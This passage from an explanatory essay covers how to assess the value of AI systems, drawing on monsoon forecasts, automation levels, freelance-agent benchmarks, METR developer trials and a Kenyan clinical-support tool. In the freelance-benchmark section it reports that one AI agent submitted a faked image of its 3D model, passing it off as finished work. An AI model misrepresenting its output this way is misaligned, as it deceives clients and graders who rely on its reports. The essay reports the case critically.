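| Feedback data | Results from homes where the system is running | Fraud reports on payments that the retailer approved |

The judgment box is the hardest to fill in. Cameras all over the house would improve the prediction, but many owners would rather put up with false alarms than be watched. Agrawal and colleagues concede that privacy is difficult to quantify.

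The canvas also lacks a box for what the company would do without the prediction. A manager could fill in all seven boxes for the detector in the 40-cost case and never notice that approving everything earns more. Anyone who uses the canvas to judge benefit should add a note next to the outcome box with the best result the company could get without the system.

### Monsoon forecasts in India

Researchers can test whether people change their decisions when they receive a forecast. Much of the best evidence comes from Indian farmers, who have to choose crops and buy seed before they know when the monsoon will arrive. In *The value of forecasts*, a 2022 trial in the state of Telangana, Burlig, Jina and colleagues randomly assigned 250 villages to receive a forecast, an insurance product or neither. According to *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary by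 J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomized trials, the forecast came about 40 days before the rains and would have been right in roughly 73% of the past fifty years.

The forecast was for an average year, so it was bad news for farmers who had expected an early monsoon and good news for those who had expected a late one. It moved farmers' beliefs 27% closer to the predicted date than those in the comparison villages. What they then did depended on what they had believed before:

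| The forecast, compared with what the farmer expected | Change in land cultivated | Change in farm profit, leaving out flooded farms |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | −22% | −$341 |
| The same | None | None |
| Better | +21% | +$493 |

The middle row fits the theory, since those farmers received the same accurate forecast as everyone else but it gave them no reason to act differently. The profit figures are much less reliable than the land figures, because severe floods hit the area that season and the estimates are imprecise even without the flooded farms. A fall in farm profit also doesn't show that the forecast hurt anyone, since some evidence suggests that farmers who received bad news put more effort into other businesses. Across all farmers who received the forecast, food consumption per person rose by 7% and a broad index of welfare by 0.06 standard deviations, a small gain at low cost. The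 forecast was very accurate in 2022, so the trial can't show what farmers lose in a year when it is wrong.

New Kerala's *How AI is Transforming Indian Farms* reports that in 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's local arrival to 38,845,214 farmers in 13 states. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), who designed the forecasts, explain in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* that they started from Blackwell's theorem and sent probabilities instead of advice because they couldn't see each farmer's payoffs. A 30% chance that a dry spell will follow the first rains may be too much for a family that lives off its crop, but acceptable to one with a steady income from elsewhere. A message such as "do not plant yet" would garble the forecast, in Blackwell's sense, by leaving out the probability, and it would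 be the wrong advice for the second family.

The team also tested forecasts against what farmers could already expect, which is a stricter standard than the conventional comparison with the historical pattern of arrival dates. In one region, if the rains haven't come by 26 June, that pattern implies a 9% chance that they will arrive in the following week. But a farmer who takes into account that the fields are still dry should put the chance at 42%, so a forecast can improve on 9% without adding to what farmers already know. By the stricter standard, the AI weather models were not good enough by themselves more than a week ahead. The team therefore blended two of them, from Google and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with a statistical model of farmers' expectations. At one week, the blend improved on that statistical model by about 15% on a standard measure of error,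 and it kept a smaller advantage out to four weeks.

Late forecasts reduced the programme's value in some places. In seven of the 28 forecast areas, the rains had begun, by the agricultural definition, before the first message went out. Aitken and colleagues exclude these forecasts when they score accuracy. That is reasonable for judging the model, but anyone assessing the programme's benefit should count them as messages that came too late to help anyone decide when to plant.

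The ministry's phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar found that 31–52% of farmers had adjusted their planting decisions. Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing* lists sowing time and land preparation among the changes. These are farmers' own accounts, so they are weaker evidence than the Telangana trial. In an earlier survey cited in Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*, 90% of farmers called such forecasts useful for planting decisions. That result is less informative than the phone surveys, because farmers can find a forecast useful and still do what they had planned.

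Aitken and colleagues argue that changed decisions are a better test than harvests. One season shows only one of the many ways the weather could have turned out, and a cautious farmer may sensibly buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a good year. Howard's example of a bidder whose information backfires more often than it helps supports their argument. But the argument holds only if farmers understand the forecast and it is better than what they already believed. A retailer that follows the detector when wrong refusals cost 40 also changes many decisions, but its result falls from 0.94 to 0.433.

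The surveys make a benefit likely but don't show how large it is. Michael Kremer, an economist who worked on the forecasts, estimates the benefit to farmers at more than $100 for every dollar the government invested, according to *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*. A very high return is plausible because text messages cost so little, but knowing what share of farmers changed their plans isn't enough to confirm any particular figure. In the same article, the plant physiologist Arun Shanker objects that the messages should combine rainfall with soil moisture, heat stress and the stage of the crop. Blackwell's theorem supports his argument as long as farmers can absorb the extra detail, since adding information to a signal can't make it less useful to someone who interprets it correctly.

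### Missing actions, missing payoffs and opponents

Calculating the value of information requires a list of possible actions, and an incomplete list can make the answer badly wrong. The detector is worth nothing to the retailer for whom a wrong refusal costs 40. Suppose that retailer can also ask a customer for extra proof of identity, at a cost of 2 per payment, and that this always exposes a thief. Checking every payment would yield 0.94, the same as approving them all. Checking only the flagged payments would yield 2.41, so the detector is now worth 1.47, more than in the original example.

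The retailer thought of another way to respond to a flag without changing the detector. Better predictions can also make new actions practical. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a home alarm with no false alarms might justify a device that traps intruders on the spot. A contributor to *Value of Information*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that in choosing a career, listing the options is probably harder than picking one. An AI system that suggests an option nobody had considered may be very valuable, but its value can't be calculated beforehand from the options already listed.

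A missing payoff is easier to handle if it is the only one. A retailer that can't say exactly what a wrong refusal costs may still be confident that the cost is below 30, which is enough to justify using the original detector. The assessor can report the break-even figure and let the user judge whether the actual value is above or below it. This stops working when several payoffs are uncertain or people disagree about them.

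The retailer's payoffs also leave out most of the trouble to honest customers. A wrong refusal might cost the retailer 5, but 40 with that trouble included. In that case, using the detector gains the retailer 1.208 per payment but lowers the result with customers' trouble included from 0.94 to 0.433. The rule that information can't do harm holds only for the person who decides, and only when harm is measured by that person's own payoffs.

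Even that protection can fail when other people react to what the decision-maker knows. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives the example of two manufacturers choosing how much to produce. Say that production is free and the price is 12 minus their total output. If neither sees the other's decision before choosing, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the second firm can see the first firm's output before choosing, the first firm makes 6 units. The second firm's best reply is to make 3, which earns it 9. The second firm is worse off with the extra information because the first firm knows it has that information. A retailer faces a similar risk if thieves know what its detector looks for, since they can then design their orders to pass.

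## Deciding which steps people keep and which the AI performs

A retailer that knows the value of a fraud score still has to decide whether a clerk reads the score and makes the choice or software refuses the payment automatically. Whether the score saves or wastes hours of work can depend on this decision, because people spend time checking what the AI did and fixing its mistakes.

### Four stages, each with its own level

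*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a single label such as "80% automated" gives little information about a system.

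The scale for decisions and actions has ten levels. At level 4 the computer suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves, at level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without consulting or informing anyone. The table applies the four stages to three systems that might handle Smith's shoe order.

| Stage | Nearest step in the data-to-outcome chain | Tool that only advises | Tool that acts after approval | Agent that acts alone |
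|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Data | Software collects the order and the customer's history | The same | The agent chooses what to look up |
| Analysing it | Information | Software puts the chance of fraud at 20% | The same | The agent makes its own estimate |
| Selecting a decision | Insight, leading to action | Software suggests a refusal and a clerk decides (level 4) | Software proposes a refusal and a clerk says yes or no (level 5) | The agent decides |
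| Carrying it out | Action | The clerk refuses the payment | Software refuses it once the clerk agrees | The agent refuses it and may tell someone afterwards (level 7 or above) |

The adviser and the approval tool do the same gathering and analysis. They may contain the same model, with the same accuracy, so an assessor can't use an accuracy test to determine which of the two a retailer has bought.

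Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They therefore judge a design first by its effects on its user: mental workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill. They judge it second by its reliability, the consequences of a wrong action and how easily it fits into existing work.

Complacency matters most for the approval tool. A clerk who has seen a hundred sensible proposals may approve the next one without reading it. The tool then works like an agent, although its documentation still describes a person in charge. An assessor can test for this by including some bad proposals and counting how many the clerk rejects. Loss of skill takes longer to show. A clerk who hasn't investigated a payment for a year will probably do it slowly and badly when the software fails.

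### Agents and the claim that AI only predicts

Agrawal and colleagues treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper and leaves judgment to people. That fairly describes a model that scores payments for fraud. In a narrow sense, it also describes the language model inside an agent, which generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. But other software executes some of that text as commands, so an instruction to refuse a payment takes effect without anyone reading it.

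So the claim is accurate about how the technology works, but it is not a useful guide to which steps people keep and which the AI performs. *The Agentic Automation Canvas* (Lobentanzer, 2026) calls the change an inversion of control, in which the system takes control of the task and people step back from moment-to-moment decisions.

Judgment is still involved when this happens, but it is harder to find. Suppose a retailer tells an agent to "stop fraud without annoying good customers", without specifying what a wrong refusal costs. The agent's choices will still imply a figure. With the payoffs from the fraud detector example (+3 for approving a good payment, −100 for approving a fraud), an agent that refuses orders with a 15% chance of fraud is acting as if a wrong refusal costs less than about 15. The retailer can run test orders through the agent, find the probability at which it starts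 to refuse, and work backwards to the implied cost. If that cost looks wrong, the retailer can put a better one in the instructions.

This only works for choices that somebody thought to test. A scoring model informs one decision, but an agent may also write to the customer or close the account, and each of these actions has its own payoffs.

### Freelance projects from start to finish

How much of a job an agent can do alone is partly an empirical question. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each includes a written brief, input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

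An agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version of the work. Human evaluators compare it with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's version is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, run at high effort, in November 2026.

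Better models explain only part of the rise. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the July 2026 update, reports 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 and describes several changes to the set-up. A second agent now played a demanding client, opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on a project, and other models up to $50. The median project cost $200 when a person did it, not far above the $150 cap, so a high automation rate need not mean a large saving.

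The index has a separate measure of cost, called "autoflation". It is the fall in the cost of the whole set of projects if a client always uses the cheapest method that works, whether human or AI. For a project that the AI fails, the formula counts only the professional's fee. A real client would also pay for the failed attempt and for someone to discover that it had failed.

Faulty work can be hard to detect. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of its model, and evaluators could detect the fake only by opening the 3D file. Automated graders that the index's developers had calibrated on older systems overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of nearly three and Claude Opus 4.8's by a factor of about two and a half. The graders mostly ranked the systems correctly, so they may be good enough for choosing between two agents, but a client can't rely on them to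 decide whether to accept the finished work.

Even a perfect score on the index would measure only output. The evaluators judge whether a client would accept an animation, but the outcome for that client is whether the animation sells anything. The professional's animation may not have sold anything either. Mazeika and colleagues also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results, and projects that require interacting with other people. These exclusions make sense for a repeatable test, but they remove some of the jobs in which output and outcome are most likely to differ. In *Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory*, Coiera (2019) warns more generally against assuming that a good result at one step carries over to the next.

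The index also makes the first of the four stages easier than it is in most jobs, because the brief and files contain everything the agent needs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran a test closer to ordinary employment, in which models had to gather the context themselves for tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against Epoch's marking criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Fable 5.2, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

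This is compatible with 41.3% on the freelance index. An agent can complete many self-contained projects and still fall short in a job where much of the work is finding out what is wanted. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that the employer saves 65% of the time. A report that meets two thirds of the criteria may need an hour's editing, or it may be quicker to start again.

### Net time saved

Lobentanzer's Agentic Automation Canvas is a planning form for this kind of estimate. An agent's future users and developers fill it in together, ideally before development starts. For each task, they enter the monthly volume, the time it takes now, the time they expect to save, and how confident each group is. The canvas then subtracts the time people will spend overseeing the agent.

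It has no separate term for work that a person has to redo, but one is easy to add. Let T be the time the task takes by hand, r the time to review the agent's work, and p the share of cases in which the reviewer rejects the work and somebody does the task from scratch. Then

net time saved per task = T − r − p × T

For a 60-minute task with a 10-minute review and a 15% redo rate, the agent saves 60 − 10 − 9 = 41 minutes. At 200 tasks a month, that is about 137 hours, compared with 200 hours if review and rework are ignored.

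The next table varies both figures for the same 60-minute task.

| Review time | 5% redone | 15% redone | 30% redone | 50% redone | 75% redone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 47 | 41 | 32 | 20 | 5 |
| 20 minutes | 37 | 31 | 22 | 10 | −5 |
| 30 minutes | 27 | 21 | 12 | 0 | −15 |
| 45 minutes | 12 | 6 | −3 | −15 | −30 |

If each review takes 10 minutes, the gain disappears only when people redo about 83% of the tasks. If they redo 15%, it disappears when each review takes 51 minutes. So an agent can be worth using even if it is unreliable, as long as its mistakes are quick to spot, while a fairly reliable one may not be if checking its work means doing most of the task again. Time spent writing instructions also reduces the gain and should be added to r.

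The same formula can be used to estimate how much professional work a client could avoid because of the rise on the Remote Labor Index. If a project is of the median length, 11.5 hours, and a professional starts afresh whenever the agent fails, trying the agent first avoids an average of 17 minutes of professional work at a success rate of 2.5%, and 4 hours and 45 minutes at 41.3%. Trying the agent saves time if briefing it and checking the result take less time than that, which was hardly possible in 2025 but is now quite plausible for many projects. A client who knows which kinds of project the agent usually gets right can save more time by sending it only those.

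Removing the review turns the approval tool into an agent that acts alone. In the 60-minute example, review and rework take 19 minutes per task. Removing them saves that time, but the mistakes in 15% of cases now take effect. If each mistake takes C minutes to fix, the average repair time per task is 0.15 × C, which equals 19 minutes when C is about 127. So the system's owner should keep the review only if a mistake takes more than about two hours to fix.

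That assumes the reviewer catches every failure. If a complacent reviewer catches only half of them, the 10-minute review saves time overall only when a mistake would waste more than about 193 minutes. Some mistakes can't be measured in minutes, because no one can undo them or because they harm someone who was never consulted, such as the honest customer whose account the agent closed. For those, the case for keeping a person at the decision stage has to rest on the harm itself.

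Lobentanzer is applying the canvas to projects where teams record the expected benefits in advance, but doesn't yet report how these expectations compare with the results. The comparison matters because most entries are people's own estimates, including how long the task takes without AI.

### METR's trials of experienced developers

The clearest evidence that such estimates can be badly wrong comes from two randomized trials of software developers by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they already knew well. The developers chose the tasks, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. Because every developer did some tasks with AI and some without, differences in skill between developers couldn't explain the result.

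The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they believed AI had cut their time by about 20%. If they had filled in a canvas for a 60-minute task, they would have entered a saving of 12 minutes, although the measured effect was an increase of more than 11 minutes.

The trial was small, and its participants knew their own code deeply, so they had less to gain from help than newcomers would. The choice of tasks may also have affected the result. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended tasks on which AI might have helped more. These limitations don't explain why the developers misjudged the tasks they did submit.

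METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The estimates now pointed the other way:

| Group | Change in time when developers could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

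Both later intervals include zero, so they don't establish a speed-up on their own. METR thinks the true effect is probably larger than these figures, because the study missed the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

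Timing tasks had also become harder, because developers often started something else while an agent worked, and it's unclear how much of the wait belongs to the first task. METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but that its data are very weak evidence for how much more. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a speed-up of about 20%, compared with roughly 6% before adjustment, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high figure.

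Workers' own estimates are far higher. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but doesn't matter much to the project. If nobody would have built the dashboard without AI, the formula above would overstate the time saved, because it would count hours that nobody would have spent.

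The survey sample is weak because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may be better calibrated, or they may give that trial too much weight. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

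METR's latest design no longer lets participants choose their tasks. In a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model.) METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

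The pilot avoids the two problems that spoiled the second trial, because participants couldn't withhold tasks on which they wanted AI and none of them had to work without it. But it compares one model with another, which is the right comparison only for a team that already uses the older model and is deciding whether to switch, and one script is a narrow basis for that decision. The 1.8 can't be compared directly with the 19% slowdown, because the pilot had no group working without AI.

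## Measuring each step up to the outcome

An AI system may save a team time without making its customers or patients better off. An assessor has to measure what happens at each step to find out where a benefit appears or gets lost. Medicine has some of the best worked examples, because clinics record what their staff do and can phone patients afterwards.

### Coiera's five steps

Coiera's information value chain traces how information shown on a screen can affect a patient. The middle column below uses Coiera's example of a doctor reading test results. The last column draws on *Optimizing Digital Health Informatics* (Gude, van der Veer and colleagues, 2016), which lists events that software can log when it issues alerts and results that clinics can look up later.

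| Step | A doctor reads test results | What to count for an alert system |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The doctor opens the patient's record | Alerts generated |
| Information received | One result is new to the doctor | Alerts noticed or opened |
| Decision changed | The doctor decides to switch drugs | Alerts dismissed, prescriptions changed |
| Care process altered | The patient stops one drug and starts another | Medicines dispensed, tests ordered |
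| Outcome changed | The patient does better, or worse | Illness, deaths, unplanned hospital admissions |

Coiera's chain is the same as the data-to-outcome chain except that it has no step for insight, so an appraisal counts only when it changes a decision. This makes the chain easier to measure, because a log can record a new prescription but not a thought. However, a decision has changed only if it differs from the one the doctor would have made without the information, and the log can't show what that would have been.

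The *conversion rate* is the share of cases at one step that go on to the next. If doctors open 1,000 records, learn something new from 200 and change 20 decisions, the conversion rates are 20% and 10%. Coiera expects the number of events to fall along the chain while the value of each event rises, since preventing an injury is worth more than making an alert easier to read. But where staff are scarce and expensive, saving their time at the first step may be worth a great deal.

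To combine number and value, Coiera gives each step a *utility*, a figure from 0 to 1 for how much people value reaching it. Then

path expected utility of a step = its utility × the conversion rates of all the steps up to and including it

Coiera assigns a utility to every step, not only to the final result as in an ordinary decision tree, because a chain can sensibly end early, for example when someone only needed to read a record. Each step's path expected utility therefore describes a chain that stops there, so adding the five together would count the same case several times.

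### An audit that stalled

Coiera's worked example is cardiac rehabilitation in the Netherlands. Teams of doctors, nurses and therapists received regular reports of their centre's scores on indicators such as whether patients left with a letter listing their remaining lifestyle goals. The teams chose which indicators to work on and planned how to improve them.

| Step | Indicators | Conversion rate | Utility | Path expected utility |
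|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction: in the reports | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Information received: abnormal | 614 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Decision changed: chosen for action | 379 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Care process altered: acted on | 31 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Outcome changed | 0 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The fourth figure in the last column, for example, is 0.92 × 1.00 × 0.61 × 0.62 × 0.08, or about 0.03. The utilities hardly differ, so the conversion rates account for nearly all of the pattern. The largest drop is between deciding and acting. Coiera concludes that a better reporting tool would not have helped, and that the teams probably needed more resources and leadership. The arithmetic supports this. If the teams had chosen all 614 abnormal indicators and still acted on 8% of them, they would have acted on about 50. If they had chosen the same 379 but acted on half of them,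 they would have acted on about 190.

The counts are less certain than they look in the table. Gude and colleagues describe the 614 as indicators that fell below the benchmark, in 50 reports. But the original field study, Gude, van Engen-Verheul and colleagues' *How does audit and feedback influence intentions of health professionals*, gives 614 as the total number of indicators in the reports, including those that met the benchmark. The second description is more plausible, because Gude and colleagues also found that teams left out half of the indicators below the benchmark. If all 614 had been below it, teams would have chosen about half of them, not 62%. The 1,000 appears in neither paper and may be a round number that Coiera added for illustration.

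If 614 is the total, 379 out of 614 doesn't measure how often bad news led to a decision. The field study suggests that the link between bad news and decisions was weak, since teams ignored the benchmarks in 48% of their selections. Some disagreed with the benchmark, some thought improvement wasn't feasible, and some didn't consider the indicator important.

The 8% is probably too low as well. Teams often chose the same indicator again because they hadn't finished the work, so one unfinished plan could be counted several times among the 379. In the full trial, teams achieved 49 of 233 improvement goals, or 21% (Gude, van Engen-Verheul and colleagues, 2016, *Effect of a web-based audit and feedback intervention with outreach visits*).

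The final zero reflects the trial's finding of no significant difference on any of 17 measures, 11 of care and six of patient outcomes, across 14,847 patients. Twelve centres received feedback on psychosocial care and six on physical rehabilitation, so that each group could serve as a comparison for the other. The zero is not a count of actions that helped patients, because nobody tracked whether each of the 31 completed actions had helped someone.

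Coiera's diagnosis still holds, because a completion rate of 21% also means that most of the plans were not completed. But an assessor would need better figures to predict the benefit of fixing that step.

### A correction to the gene-test example

Coiera also uses utilities to calculate the value of information, in an example that contains two mistakes. A doctor searches a patient's record for a genetic test result that shows which of two drugs will work. The chance of finding the result is 0.4, and finding it has a utility of 0.9. Prescribing without it has a utility of 0.1. Multiplying each probability by its utility gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Coiera prints the value of the information as "0.36 – 0.6 = 0.3", and one mistake is that 0.6 should be 0.06.

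The standard way to value access to the record is to compare expected utility with and without it. With access, the expected utility is 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42. Without access, the doctor always prescribes without seeing the result, and the expected utility is 0.10. The value of access is 0.42 − 0.10 = 0.32. The corrected subtraction does give 0.30, but it compares finding the result with failing to find it, which are two possible outcomes of the same choice to look in the record.

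The two answers are close only because the chance of finding the result, 0.4, is near one half. If the chance were 0.05, Coiera's method would give −0.05, as though looking at the record did harm, while the standard comparison would give 0.04. If the doctor were certain to find the result, Coiera's method would give 0.90 and the standard one 0.80, which is the full difference between prescribing with the result and without it.

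### AI Consult in 2025

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built a language-model tool called AI Consult into its electronic patient records. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and often no senior colleague to ask. Whenever a clinical officer finishes part of the record, the tool sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow marks comments that are optional to read, and red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

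*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues in the same 15 clinics who didn't. Penda had randomly assigned the clinicians to the two groups. The study reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

Penda also ran the tool in "shadow mode" for the clinicians without access, logging the alerts but hiding them. This was the study's best feature for measuring a chain, because it supplied the missing comparison at the decision step. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last signal on some part of the record was still red. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing few decisions. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed clinicians how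 they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't.

This is good evidence that the alerts changed what clinicians entered in the record. It is weaker evidence of better decisions, because GPT-4o judged whether the problem had gone away, and the ranking gave clinicians a reason to make entries that GPT-4o would accept.

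Korom and colleagues therefore asked 108 physicians to rate the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. In the main period, from March 2025, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. During the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, and the confidence interval included zero. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so an assessor who stopped after February might have blamed the model for a problem in how Penda introduced it.

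The physicians rated written records, and the tool made those records longer. By the end, the typical note had 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the errors that disappeared may therefore have been omissions from the notes rather than mistakes in care. This possibility matters most for history-taking, where errors fell by 32%. Longer notes are a less convincing explanation for the drop in wrong medicines, which the physicians also found.

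The results for patients were inconclusive. Among those who answered a follow-up call eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the comparison group did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients have no answer on record. Taken at face value, the figures mean that every 1,000 visits had about 72 fewer treatment errors and five fewer patients still unwell, or about one fewer unwell patient for every 14 errors avoided. Such a low rate is plausible because most people with a cough or a fever recover whatever the clinician does, and because the errors included failing to explain the treatment or arrange a follow-up.

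Another patient measure was misleading. Patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after a prescription that physicians rated inappropriate (7.9%) than after an appropriate one (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinic that judged quality by these visits would count unnecessary antibiotics as good care.

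Two deaths show how much can depend on the second step. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who had no access to the tool, whose hidden log contained several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. An infant with low oxygen levels died in the group whose clinicians had access. The tool had produced red alerts recommending oxygen, but it didn't display alerts reliably at the time, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

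### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger test of outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and covered 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failure, without knowing who had used the tool.

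| Step | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 155,450 signals in 20,589 visits | The tool ran automatically during consultations |
| Information received | Alerts unreliable at first, then faster | 92% of 1,000 red-alert responses safe and appropriate |
| Decision changed | 20% of visits left in red, against 40% | Advice followed fully in 19.5% of those cases, partly in 57.3% |
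| Care process altered | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | Better notes, but no clear change in prescribing |
| Outcome changed | 3.8% not feeling better, against 4.3% | 2.2% treatment failure, against 2.0% |

The figures in either column cannot be multiplied together the way Coiera multiplies the audit figures, because the 92% concerns red alerts, the ratings of notes come from a separate sample of 2,000 visits, and the failure rate covers every patient in the analysis.

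The decision row also shows how much a conversion rate depends on its definition. The rate is 19.5% if only full adherence counts as a changed decision, and 77% if partial adherence counts too. Clinicians are entitled to reject advice, so low adherence isn't bad in itself, but the physicians judged the clinicians' response to the advice justified in only 28% of cases.

At the fourth step, the physicians rated the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes more highly when clinicians had the tool, with the odds of a better rating about 1.7 times as high on each. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports this in its headline and says below it that patient outcomes did not differ significantly. But the software let clinicians copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the physicians may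 partly have been grading GPT-4o's writing. Among measures that depend less on the notes, the trial found no clear difference in whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, although the numbers were too small to rule one out. Spending on antibiotics did fall, by $0.15 per patient, compared with $0.04 for running the model. That comparison leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system, and the researchers chose to make it only after the trial.

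### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians didn't (2.0%). Based on these counts, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. But the trial's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, meaning 23% lower odds with the tool.

The likely reason is that Agweyu and colleagues randomized clinicians rather than patients, and the two groups of clinicians ended up working in different places. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If the clinics with more treatment failures also had more of the tool's users, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. In this invented example, the tool cuts failures by a fifth at both clinics:

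| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The adjusted analysis is the better guide because it accounts for differences between clinics and between individual clinicians, but it is still open to doubt. The trial recorded 196 failures among 103 clinicians, an average of fewer than two each, which is little information for judging whose patients usually do badly. The article doesn't give failure rates for each clinic, so readers can't check how much of the reversal is due to differences between clinics. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but they were likely to agree because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

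The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues translate this into a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. If the same range applied to all of Penda's 400,000 visits a year, it would run from 5,200 fewer failures to 400 more. A worthwhile benefit is therefore possible, but so is a small harm. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. A reader could easily take this to mean that fewer patients in the AI group had a treatment failure, when more did.

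The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a smaller effect takes far more patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference. By the usual sample-size formula, with the trial's own allowance for patients who share a clinician, that is about enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1.75%, while a fall to 1.5% would require about 32,000. The 2025 reduction in treatment errors can be detected with roughly 2,000 visits, because errors are much more common than treatment failures.

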